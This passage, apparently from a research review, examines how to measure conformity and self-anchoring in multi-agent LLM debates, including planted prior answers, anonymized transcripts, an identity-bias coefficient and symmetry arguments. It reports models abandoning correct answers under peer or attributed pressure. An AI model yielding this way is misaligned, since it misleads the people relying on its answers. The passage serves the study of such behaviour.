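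Simple copying doesn't explain the result either. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of the answers it had actually given, so it was clearly still using the question. However, it kept about a quarter of the planted mistakes on a very easy task, although some of those trials included advice that supported the mistake.

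Psychologists cannot make a person forget an answer on demand, so they have varied commitment instead. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had students judge the lengths of lines, as Asch had done. Before hearing the others' judgments, some students wrote nothing down, while others wrote their own judgment on an erasable pad, on paper they would throw away, or on a sheet they signed and handed in. Students who had committed on paper followed the wrong majority less often. But those who wrote nothing had also seen the lines and presumably remembered what they thought. The experiment therefore varied how committed students were to a judgment, whereas the hidden condition in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment removes the judgment altogether.

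### Newer models and the word "your"

The models in that experiment are now old, and some evidence suggests that the effect has weakened. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then asked again, adding a line saying that the model itself, the user or another AI had given a rating that the model had not originally preferred. They counted the model as committed if it now gave that rating a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred.

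GPT-4o committed to 91% of the planted ratings when the prompt attributed them to itself, 44% when it attributed them to the user and 17% when it attributed them to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%. The five models that Wang and Koch class as newer also committed more often to ratings described as their own than to ratings attributed to another AI, but the gap was smaller, ranging from 5 points in GPT-5.4 to 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max.

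This is a related experiment, not a replication. Moral dilemmas have no correct answer for the model to work out again. The model also never gave the "previous answers" attributed to it, so it might reject them because they didn't match what it would say. Self-anchoring in a debate involves answers the model did give and would often give again. The results are still a good reason not to use an estimate from GPT-4o in a test of a newer model.

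Wang and Koch also varied the opening words of the self-attributed version, "Note that your previous answer was". In a smaller sample, GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of cases with both "Note that" and "your", 24.2% with "your" alone, 13.3% with "Note that" alone and 10.8% with neither. Across the four models in this sample, "your" made a significant difference and "Note that" did not, although neither had much effect on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini. Adding "your" to a prompt template can therefore move some models from the unmarked level to the marked one.

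### An answer in the model's own turn

Leaving out "your" is not enough if the answer is still in an assistant message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. The errors ranged from claiming that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui summarises the difference as a "blind spot":

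```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn)
                 / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)
```

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

This is direct evidence that a model treats identical text differently depending on the role attached to it. However, role and position changed together in Tsui's set-up, because the model continued writing from an error in its own turn but began a new reply after an error in the user's message. Tsui therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role. A debate differs in an important way, since the agent always begins a new reply after reading its peer's response. That alone may make it more likely to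 check for errors, as adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

A full chat history also shows an agent the reasoning behind its earlier answer, including any mistakes. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and found that mistakes and habits of style carried over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for code using one data visualisation method and later asked for a different method. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the prompt, but when the reply was included, it copied over a setting that belonged to the first method and introduced a bug. An agent that can read its Round 0 reasoning may likewise repeat a faulty step and reach the same answer without being particularly attached to it.

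Huang and colleagues replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "[Response provided]". This keeps the alternation of turns but makes the prompt much shorter, and an odd placeholder such as this or "xx" might itself affect the answer. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) instead replaces the content of each reply with neutral waiting text of the same length and keeps everything else the same. A debate experiment could use this method to compare the own-turn level with the absent level without changing the length of the prompt.

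### Asking again with the earlier answer in the prompt

Hao and colleagues collected data relevant to self-anchoring without peers. They asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions three times in identical fresh calls, which gave 594 answers. They then showed the model each answer as its own previous answer, without the reasoning, and asked the question again in one of two wordings.

| Final request | Previous answer in the prompt? | Answers that differed |
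|---|---|---|
| None beyond the question itself | No | 22.4% of pairs |
| "Please answer this question again based on the above information" | Yes | 8.8% |
| "Please reconsider this question based on the above information" | Yes | 16.7% |

If the previous answer had no effect, the new answer would differ from it about as often as two fresh, independent answers differ from each other, which is 22.4% of the time. With the neutral wording it differed only 8.8% of the time, so about three fifths of the expected changes did not happen. Self-anchoring is the obvious explanation, and it fits what Kumaran and colleagues found for GPT-4o with neutral advice.

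But the second call includes two things the fresh calls don't have, the previous answer and a closing request. The wording of that request clearly matters, because changing "answer again" to "reconsider" moved the rate by 7.9 points, more than half of the 13.6-point gap between "answer again" and the fresh calls. With "reconsider", the gap is only 5.7 points and the confidence intervals overlap.

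The missing run would use the "answer again" wording but withhold the previous answer. If about 22% of answers changed in that run, the whole gap would come from seeing the answer, not from the wording. If 15% changed, self-anchoring could explain at most 6 of the 13.6 points. Separating the effect of an answer marked as the model's own from the effect of any answer in the prompt would take another run, in which the same answer appears under someone else's name.

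### A separate call for the solitary answer

The simplest way to withhold memory is to leave the model's solitary answer out of the later prompt. In the main experiment of *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the model receives a question along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Soffer and colleagues count it as conformity when the model drops the answer it gave alone and adopts the peers' answer. As they describe it, the prompt contains the task and the peers' responses, so the model has no earlier answer of its own to anchor on.

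Across 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, conformity averaged 13.3% when the peers had no group label. It fell to 6.7% when the researchers told the models to reason step by step. Reasoning also made the tasks easier, and a model that solves a question more reliably will reach its original answer again more often, so the drop need not mean that reasoning makes a model more resistant to its peers.

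Average conformity also rose to 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Even an arbitrary division into "Group Blue" and "Group Green" produced rates of 16.4% for the model's own group and 4.2% for the other. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the peers' labels better than comparing either with unlabelled peers, because the system prompt assigns the model itself to a group only in the labelled conditions. With step-by-step reasoning, most of the group effects were no longer statistically significant.

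Withholding the solitary answer rules out self-anchoring to it, but the 13.3% is still not a pure measure of peer influence. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question 85% of the time and spreads the remaining 15% evenly over the three wrong options. After a correct first answer, it would give the peers' particular wrong answer 5% of the time even if it ignored them. This would be more than a third of the reported average. The share would be smaller where the models are more certain, and measuring it requires a second solitary call.

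### What withholding leaves in place

Re-derivation and random variation remain at every level. Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to make the model always choose the most likely next token, does not remove the variation. Hao and colleagues used this setting for GPT-4o in their main experiments. On the GPQA questions where their agents had disagreed, 39.2% of answers still changed on reconsideration at temperature 0, compared with 47.3% at temperature 1.

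The no-peer control therefore has to use the same memory level as the debate. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o switched to the opposing answer in 87.9% of cases when its first answer was hidden. With neutral advice and the first answer still hidden, it changed its answer in 35.2% of cases, which leaves 52.7 points for the effect of the opposing advice. Using the control with the answer shown, where the change rate was only 0.7%, would put that effect at 87.2 points.

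Software can also reintroduce the agent's earlier answer. If a request refers to a conversation that OpenAI or Anthropic has stored, the old answer may enter the prompt even though the experimenter's code never sends it. Huang and colleagues describe coding assistants that summarise earlier turns, and memory tools that save information in external files for later use. These can carry an answer from one round to the next, as can a moderator's summary or a peer's reply that mentions what the agent said. Test software can also make the agent look more stable than it is if it saves responses and returns the saved text for identical prompts, because two supposedly independent calls will then always agree.

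Each question, like each round, needs a fresh conversation. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a Yes or No in a model's own turn and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. The first answer affected the second in all 22 open models, and in 21 of them it moved the probability of a Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. The direction of the effect varied. In one model, a Yes raised the chance of another Yes for 12% of the question pairs under a survey prompt and for 81% under a general assistant prompt. A researcher who reuses a conversation therefore can't correct for the effect afterwards by assuming that agents simply try to be consistent.

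A simple test for leaks is to put a random code word into every Round 0 prompt and ask for it in a fresh Round 1 call. The experimenter should supply the word instead of asking the agent to think of one. In one experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and found no specific choice that it could later retrieve. When they wrote a choice into the prompt, the model assigned that option about 99.9% probability in its answer. With thousands of possible code words, even one correct reply would be strong evidence that something from Round 0 had reached Round 1. A wrong reply is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a summary could omit the code word but include the answer. The experimenter should also save the full text of each request, including anything the framework adds, and search it for the Round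 0 answer.

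## Hiding which response was the agent's own

If a stateless agent's earlier answer is still in the transcript, the experimenter can at least leave it unmarked. Choi and colleagues call this response anonymization in a paper published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They developed it to reduce bias in debates and tested it on 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Their comparison of marked and unmarked transcripts is also useful for designing tests, because it shows what effect the labels had.

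### The two prompts

In the running example, Agent 1 answered A in Round 0 and Agent 2 answered B. The table shows what Agent 2 reads after the question in Round 1.

| Part of the prompt | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "This was your most recent opinion:" | "Based on the following opinions from agents:" |
| Response shown first | B, with its reasoning | A or B, in random order |
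| Line before the other response | "Based on the following other agents' opinions:" | None, only a number |
| Response shown last | A, with its reasoning | Whichever is left |
| Request | "Consider these agents' opinions to provide an updated response to the question." | The same |

One published example is about an infant with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. A Llama-8B agent had correctly chosen a temporary lactase deficiency. Its peer had argued that the infant probably couldn't digest the lactose in cow's milk, which supports the same diagnosis, but had then picked the letter for fructose intolerance. With the marked prompt, the agent reached the correct answer again, then considered the other agent's opinion and switched to the wrong letter. With the unmarked prompt, it compared the two explanations and kept the correct answer. Choi and colleagues picked this case to illustrate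 their point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The prompts differ in the order of the responses as well as in their labels. In the marked prompt, the agent's own response always comes first and the peer's last. Suppose a model ignores the labels but sides with whichever response it read last 60% of the time. In the marked prompt, it will adopt the peer's answer in 60% of disagreements and repeat its own in 40%. With the order randomised, both figures will be 50%. The labels would then seem to make the model defer to its peer, although only the order had an effect.

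Models do have such leanings, and the direction varies. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 59 model versions to choose from lists in which any option was acceptable. The models chose the first option more often than expected in 266 of 711 combinations of model, task and list, and less often in 211. Choosing from a list of arbitrary labels differs from weighing two arguments, but a designer can easily remove the problem by randomising the order in the marked prompt too.

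The request at the end also changes meaning, even with the same wording. In the marked prompt, "these agents" most naturally refers to the other agents, whose opinions the line above has just introduced, while in the unmarked prompt it covers both responses. An agent that sides with its peer in the marked version may therefore be partly following an instruction to consider the peer's opinion.

### Belief and identity in one formula

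To explain what the labels do, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. When the agent reads a response, it adds some weight to the number for the answer that response supports. It may give its own response a different weight from its peer's, and they call this difference identity bias.

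Write b_own for the agent's belief in its own previous answer, b_peer for its belief in the peer's, and w_own and w_peer for the weights it adds to each. Their Theorem 1 then gives both rates after a disagreement:

```
T = sum of all beliefs before reading + w_own + w_peer

conformity = (b_peer + w_peer) / T
obstinacy  = (b_own  + w_own)  / T

gap = conformity − obstinacy

    = (b_peer − b_own) / T   +   (w_peer − w_own) / T
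       belief difference          identity bias
```

The belief difference is the part of the gap that would exist even if the agent treated both responses alike. If removing the labels makes the two weights equal, the identity bias disappears and the belief difference remains. Subtracting the unmarked gap from the marked gap should therefore leave the identity bias alone. Choi and colleagues call the result the Identity Bias Coefficient:

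```
Identity Bias Coefficient = gap(marked) − gap(unmarked)
                          = (w_peer − w_own) / T
```

The coefficient is positive when the labels moved the agent towards its peer and negative when they moved it towards its own answer.

In this example, a question has two options, and the agent has a belief of 4 in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. When the answers are labelled, the agent adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's. The last two columns show two possibilities for the unmarked prompt.

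| | Marked: weights 1 and 3 | Unmarked: weights 2 and 2 | Unmarked: weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, T | 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 |
| Conformity | 5/10 = 0.5 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Obstinacy | 5/10 = 0.5 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Gap | 0 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Coefficient | | 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 | 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 |

The agent's confidence in its own answer is twice its confidence in its peer's, but a bias towards the peer exactly cancels this difference. The marked gap is therefore zero, which could easily be mistaken for a lack of bias.

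In the last column, the formula (w_peer − w_own) / T gives 0.2, but subtracting the gaps gives 0.25. The two agree only if the total weight the agent gives the responses stays the same when the labels disappear, even if the agent divides it differently. This assumption could fail, because an agent might take less notice of both responses when it doesn't know where they came from.

The problem goes away when two identical agents produce a balanced set of cases. For every disagreement in which the agent holds its answer with belief 4, there is on average another in which it holds its answer with belief 2 and its peer has the stronger belief. In this reversed case, the marked gap is (4 + 3)/10 − (2 + 1)/10 = 0.4, and the unmarked gap is +0.2 or +0.25. Averaged over both cases, the marked gap is 0.2 and the unmarked gap is 0 whichever weights apply, so the average coefficient is 0.2. The assumption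 about total weight therefore affects the result for a single question, or for a selected group such as agents that started with the correct answer, but not the overall average.

Choi and colleagues also fitted the model to some of their data. For Qwen-7B on GPQA, the fitted gap was 0.483 with labels and 0.081 without, compared with measured gaps of 0.392 and 0.061. The fit was closer on medical questions. The model therefore describes the agents' behaviour reasonably well, but the fit doesn't confirm that removing labels equalises the weights. Equal weights and identical agents should give a gap near zero, but for Llama-8B on the medical questions, the fitted gap without labels was −0.174.

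### What the labels did

Choi and colleagues tested Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. Five copies of the same model answered each question, and each copy then read its own response and one peer's. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, the professional medicine part of the MMLU knowledge test, HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the gap between conformity and obstinacy in the first round of debate, with and without labels.

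| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

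The coefficient is positive in 18 of the 20 cases. The two exceptions are Mistral-7B on medicine and on mathematics. The largest effect is for Qwen-32B on medicine, where the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The average absolute gap shrank from 0.23 to 0.07.

In the same 18 cases, agents repeated their own answers more often when the labels were removed. Qwen-32B kept its own answer in 19.2% of disagreements on medicine when that answer was labeled as its own, and in 48.8% when it wasn't. This suggests that self-anchoring was not the main effect of the labels, which is a problem for studies that hide authorship to remove self-anchoring.

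Hiding authorship therefore removes both self-anchoring to a marked answer and any extra deference to a response marked as a peer's. In these tests, the deference was usually stronger than the self-anchoring. The agents in MAC-Fairness read unmarked transcripts, so they probably defer less than the same models would in an ordinary debate, where each agent knows which response is its own. The size of the difference will depend on the model. All five models tested here are fairly small, and some are now old.

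The effect was smaller in other set-ups. When the five agents had different personas, such as a doctor, a psychologist and a programmer, the coefficient on medicine fell from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B and from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen-7B. With four disagreeing peers instead of one, Qwen-7B's coefficient fell on every benchmark.

Choi and colleagues argue that hiding authorship makes debate more trustworthy, citing two further rates. When one agent is right and its peer is wrong, subversion is how often the right agent ends up wrong, and correction is how often the wrong agent ends up right. For Qwen-32B on medicine, hiding the labels cut subversion by 64.3% and correction by only 14.9%. Subversion also fell by a larger proportion than correction in most other cases.

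Hiding authorship could stop agents from deferring to an expert. In a test with Qwen-7B on medicine, agents adopted the answers of a peer with a doctor persona 52.2% of the time with authorship labels and 34.8% without. For a peer with a general assistant persona, the rates were 64.3% and 42.9%, so both fell by a third. This evidence is thin because the two personas were about equally accurate, which gave agents no good reason to prefer the doctor, and because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 23 and 14 cases.

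### Two labels, one number

A marked transcript labels one response as the agent's own and the other as a peer's. The first label might make the agent more likely to keep its answer, and the second might make it more likely to defer to the peer. The coefficient measures only the net effect of the two labels. If one moves the gap by −0.3 and the other by +0.3, the coefficient is zero, the same as for a model that ignores the labels.

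Showing a single response and varying its stated author is a cleaner method than marking only one response in a two-agent transcript, because an agent that knows which of two responses is its own can work out who wrote the other. Satla and Nagaraj did this with three versions of a prompt, which attributed the same proposed answer to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody. On a seven-point reliability scale, models rated the answer 0.058 points higher when it was attributed to them than when it had no stated author, and 0.047 points lower when it was attributed to another assistant. The second difference was within the margin of error.

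Both effects are tiny and favour the model's own answer, whereas the labels in the debates mostly favoured the peer's. A higher rating also didn't stop the models from correcting mistakes. All 34 model versions in the matched comparison corrected every wrong proposed answer under either label, though the mistakes may have been too easy to spot for a label to matter.

Labels can have larger effects when the model has to choose between arguments. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had just answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option, either with no stated source or with a note attributing the argument to the model itself in an earlier session. The note made all seven models abandon the correct answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for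 Qwen3.5-4B. It barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B, but that model already switched 97.3% of the time without the note.

The "own" label caused switching in that experiment because it was on the argument against the model's current answer. In a debate, the label is on the agent's previous answer, so it should make the agent keep that answer. If the models that Choi and colleagues tested have the same tendency, the study's positive coefficients understate how much the peer label increases deference, because self-anchoring cancels part of the effect. This is a guess, because Choi and colleagues didn't measure the two effects separately.

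The "own" label may also matter less once someone argues back. Wang and Koch persuaded models to adopt a planted rating of a moral dilemma, then presented a counterargument. The label had strongly influenced whether GPT-4o adopted a rating, but after the counterargument GPT-4o kept about 24% of the planted ratings whether the prompt had attributed them to GPT-4o, to the user or to another AI.

Effects may also cancel out when a system reveals identity in several places. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the coefficient to a system in which three agents score political statements and may revise their scores after seeing one another's. The labels in this system were model names rather than markers of the agent's own response. Removing the names from the scores that agents exchanged changed the average movement towards peers by at most 0.018 points,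 on scales from −2 to +2. Larger effects appeared only when Dietrich also removed the name of the model that had supplied the agents with background facts. Dietrich concludes that the two sources of identity had opposite effects, so hiding only one of them would wrongly suggest that names don't matter.

### Why identical agents must come out even

The unmarked gaps in the table are mostly close to zero. This would be true of any model, however easily it conforms, and the proof doesn't depend on beliefs or weights.

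Suppose two identical agents answer the same question in Round 0, drawing their answers independently from the same distribution. Then "Agent 1 says A and Agent 2 says B" is as likely as the reverse. If the transcript is unmarked and in random order, Agent 1 gets the same prompts in both cases. Let u be the probability that it now answers A, and v the probability that it answers B.

| Agent 1 in Round 0 | Agent 2 in Round 0 | Agent 1's conformity | Agent 1's obstinacy |
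|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | v | u |
| B | A | u | v |
| Average | | (u + v) / 2 | (u + v) / 2 |

The averages are equal whatever u and v are. Since u + v is the probability that the agent doesn't choose a third answer,

```
conformity = obstinacy = (1 − share of third answers) / 2
```

The same holds for every pair of answers and every question, and so for all of them together. Choi and colleagues derive an expected gap of zero from their belief model, but it also follows from the symmetry of the design alone.

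As a result, the raw shift rate in such a test doesn't measure yielding. An agent that always sides with the better argument and an agent that ignores the transcript and answers afresh will both have a shift rate of 0.5 if they never give third answers. A shift rate of 0.47 shows only that 6% of the answers were third answers. Subtracting a no-peer control doesn't help if the control also withholds the agent's own earlier answer, because the same symmetry fixes the control rate.

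The result holds only for identical agents, so it applies to only part of MAC-Fairness. When the identity agent is an AI with no demographic or occupation, its instructions should be equivalent to the baseline agent's, which would fix its shift rate in advance. When it has a demographic, it differs from the baseline agent and its rate can vary, so the differences that Tang and colleagues report can still be informative about the assigned identity.

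Random order also matters here. If an agent's own response always came first, a preference for the first response would look like obstinacy. Averaging over both agents would also cancel this preference, provided they read the same transcript in the same order. With more than two agents, an equal split between an agent's own answer and its peers' answers is no longer the right benchmark. In a group of five whose answers all differ, an agent that picks one at random will match a peer four times out of five.

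The published unmarked rates can be compared with what symmetry predicts.

| Model and benchmark | Conformity | Obstinacy | Symmetry predicts for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, MMLU medicine | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| Qwen-7B, HellaSwag | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| Llama-8B, GPQA | 0.389 | 0.363 | 0.376 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 0.528 | 0.417 | 0.473 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.302 | 0.459 | 0.381 |
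| Llama-8B, MMLU medicine | 0.392 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

The prediction does well overall. Of the 20 unmarked gaps, 10 are positive and 17 are within 0.1 of zero. The exceptions are the last three rows of the table.

Some scatter is inevitable because the number of disagreements can be small. The four rates for Qwen-32B on medicine are all exact fractions of 125, which suggests that there were about that many disagreements. With 125 independent disagreements and no true difference, the measured gap would fall between roughly −0.18 and +0.18 in 95% of experiments. Mistral-7B's gap is negative on all four benchmarks, but this could be chance. If each sign were a coin toss, at least one of the five models would have four matching signs almost half the time. A gap would also appear if an agent could still tell which response was its own, and the published rates can't rule this out.

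A nonzero unmarked gap also distorts the coefficient. Llama-8B's coefficient on medicine is 0.307, but its marked gap is 0.151, and the other half comes from subtracting the unmarked gap. With identical agents, the expected unmarked gap is zero, so the marked gap already estimates the coefficient, and subtracting the unmarked gap mostly adds noise. The unmarked run is more useful as a check on whether the design is working. Whether measured by the coefficient or the marked gap, 18 of the 20 cases are positive.

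Sorting the cases by correctness recovers some of the lost information. When one agent is right and the other wrong, an unmarked transcript looks the same to both, so subversion is the chance of ending up wrong, correction is the chance of ending up right, and the two must add up to 1. For Qwen-32B on medicine, we can use this to roughly estimate the rates behind the published reductions, if nearly all disagreements were between a right and a wrong answer. Subversion would have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.25, and correction from about 0.9 to 0.75.

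On these figures, agents in split cases ended up right about 60% of the time with labels and 75% without. But if only 125 of the 1,360 agent answers came from split cases, overall accuracy would rise by little more than a percentage point. Choi and colleagues found accuracy largely unchanged in the three models they checked. The 75% may not come from agents weighing the arguments, since an agent that ignored the transcript and solved the question from scratch with 75% accuracy would produce the same figures.

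### Conformity without a known self

A more basic objection to measuring conformity this way is that an agent with an unmarked transcript has no position to abandon, as far as it can tell. Asch's subjects knew what they had seen and went along with the group anyway, whereas the agent reads two answers and picks one, much as a judge would. The experimenter then checks a record the agent never saw and calls the choice conformity if the answer came from the peer, or obstinacy if it came from the agent itself. The symmetry result strengthens this objection, because swapping the authors changes the experimenter's label but not what the agent reads or does.

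The best reply is to define conformity as the change that other agents' answers make to an agent's response, which doesn't require the agent to know which answer was its own. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. The researchers ask a model many times to fill in a missing word, first alone and then with other participants' answers in the prompt, and compare the two distributions of answers. They don't claim that the model feels pressure.

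Suppose an agent answers A 80% of the time when it is alone, and 50% of the time when it reads an unmarked transcript with one response for A and one for B. The transcript has moved it 30 percentage points towards B, whether or not it knows which response it wrote. This could reasonably be called influence, but the usual measure, the shift rate, does not detect it because it is 0.5 both before and after.

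Hao and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual cases. They count a case as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' responses. This happened in 29.3% of the disagreements on MMLU-Pro and 29.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Their agents knew their own previous answers, but the definition would work equally well if they didn't. Chance can still produce some of these cases. An agent that ignores its peers, but happens to switch to the peer's answer 30% of the time and otherwise keeps its own, would meet the definition in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases.

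This reply justifies the word "conformity" for a comparison with the agent's solitary answers, but not for a raw shift rate from an unmarked transcript, which involves no such comparison. The reply also leaves out part of what psychologists mean by the term. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) follows Deutsch and Gerard in separating informational conformity, where others' answers serve as evidence, from normative conformity, where people go along with a group to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. The behaviour can be identical in both cases.

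An agent that can't tell its own response from its peer's can still treat both as evidence, and if there were several peers, it could also side with a visible majority. But it can't knowingly give up its own position, and in the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, agents usually gave way more when they knew which position was theirs. Researchers can reasonably hide authorship to study how agents weigh evidence, but to learn how readily an agent gives way to others, they need to keep the labels and measure their effect.

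## How an agent can still recognise its own unmarked answer

Removing the labels hides authorship only if nothing else in the prompt reveals it. In the running example, Agent 2 reads one response for A and one for B, and is not told that it wrote the one for B. It may still be able to work this out from that response's position or wording, or from information about Agent 1 in the prompt.

An agent can't recognise its own unmarked answer if the other agent is identical to it. Suppose both run on the same model with the same instructions, answer independently in Round 0, and then read both responses in random order in a fresh call. Each response is equally likely to have come from either agent, so no feature of the writing can raise an agent's chance of picking its own above 50%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models distinguish intended from unintended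 output partly by checking it against their earlier internal activations, but an agent can't do that here because a fresh call has no activations from Round 0.

Recognition therefore needs some difference between the agents, or in how the prompt presents their responses.

### Fixed order

If the software always lists an agent's own response first, a stateless agent can't recognise that response from the order alone, because it doesn't know the rule. The order becomes a clue if the system prompt says "You are Agent 1" and the responses are numbered. Even without such a clue, an agent that favours whichever response comes first will appear to be sticking to its own answer.

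Choi and colleagues state that their unmarked prompt puts the responses in random order, but the agent's own response comes first in all three unmarked examples they print. This is only weak evidence of a fault, because random order would produce it one time in eight, and they may have arranged the examples to match the marked versions printed alongside. Their code is public, and anyone who reuses it should check the shuffling first.

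To test for an order effect, the experimenter can record the position of each response and compare how obstinate the agent is when its own response comes first and when it comes last. If the rates are 60% and 40%, position accounts for the whole 20-point difference. A fixed order rules out this comparison. It also makes any later test of recognition unreliable, because if the agent's own response is always first, a model that always picks the first response as its own would score 100%.

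### Traces of the agent's instructions

The content of a response can reveal which agent wrote it, even when the response is unmarked. In the tests with personas, Choi and colleagues instructed the doctor agent to consider herbal remedies and the patient's lifestyle, and the psychologist agent to make people feel better. If the doctor agent later reads two unmarked responses and only one discusses the patient's diet and habits, it can probably identify that one as its own.

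Personas also remove a check that works for identical agents: by symmetry, the gap between conformity and obstinacy should be zero if agents can't recognise their own answers. If one agent gives A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6, and both ignore the transcript, the average gap is −0.09 even without recognition. With personas and unmarked answers, Choi and colleagues measured positive gaps of 0.083 for Qwen-7B, 0.055 for Qwen-32B and 0.071 for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.027, 0.024 and 0.036 for identical agents. These results would fit agents that recognise a peer's response and defer to it, but differences this small could easily be chance if there were only a hundred or so disagreements.

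The problem is more serious in MAC-Fairness, where only one agent has an assigned identity. Tang and colleagues say that the hidden runs contain no additional identity cues. The software adds none, but the identity agent may add one itself because it writes its reasons before its answer. An agent with the instruction "You are a Black physician" may begin with "As a Black physician". In Round 1, it would find those words in one of the two responses and in its own system prompt, so self-anchoring could return even though the transcript is unmarked. The comparison run without a demographic lacks this clue, so subtracting its results doesn't cancel the effect. Some of the extra persistence under "Black" or "Older" could therefore come from self-anchoring.

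A researcher could estimate how often this happens by searching the Round 0 responses in the saved transcripts for words from the system prompt, then compare shift rates between responses that contain those words and responses that don't. A broader test is to give a separate model both system prompts and both responses and ask it to match them. If it matches them correctly much more than half the time, the responses contain usable clues, although the agent may not use them.

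Even a letter shown without any reasoning can help an agent guess which answer is its own. With the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 above, the first agent's own answer is A in 73% of disagreements, so it would be right that often if it always claimed A.

### A label on the peer's response

In a two-agent discussion, an agent that sees one response labelled as its peer's can tell that the other is its own. This matters for the baseline agent in MAC-Fairness, which learns its peer's identity in the revealed runs. If the software prints "Black teacher" beside a response, the baseline agent knows that the other response is its own. If the software states only on a separate line that the peer is a Black teacher, the agent still has to guess which response its peer wrote.

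The invented shift rates below assume that the label sits beside the response, and that the baseline agent defers more because it can identify its own response.

| Baseline agent | Peer is Black | Peer is White |
|---|---|---|
| Shift rate with identity hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Added by knowing which response is its own | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Added by the peer's identity | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shift rate with identity revealed | 0.63 | 0.61 |
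| Revealed minus hidden | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A researcher who reports only the 0.13 would attribute to race an effect that is mostly due to authorship. Comparing the two revealed conditions gives the correct difference, 0.13 − 0.11 = 0.02, because the 0.10 appears in both and cancels. Tang and colleagues make this comparison for Black and White, Older and Young, and Female and Male, so their main receptiveness results largely avoid this error.

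Their comparison between having a demographic and having none may be less reliable. If a peer has neither a demographic nor an occupation, there may be little or nothing to print beside its response in the revealed run, and the leak would then affect only one side of the comparison.

Cancellation also fails if the leak differs in size. Suppose the Black agent's wording already reveals its authorship in the hidden runs, so that the label adds only 0.04 by showing who wrote what. The contrasts become 0.07 and 0.11, and their difference is −0.04. The baseline agent now seems less receptive to a Black peer, although the peer's identity itself made it slightly more receptive. An extra run with a neutral label such as "another participant" on the peer's response would measure the leak directly.

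### Whether models recognise their own writing

Style becomes a clue when the agents run on different models or have very different instructions. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own text from other text, and that this ability correlated with a preference for their own text. Davidson and colleagues tested ten models that same year and found no consistent self-recognition. The models claimed as their own whichever answer they thought best.

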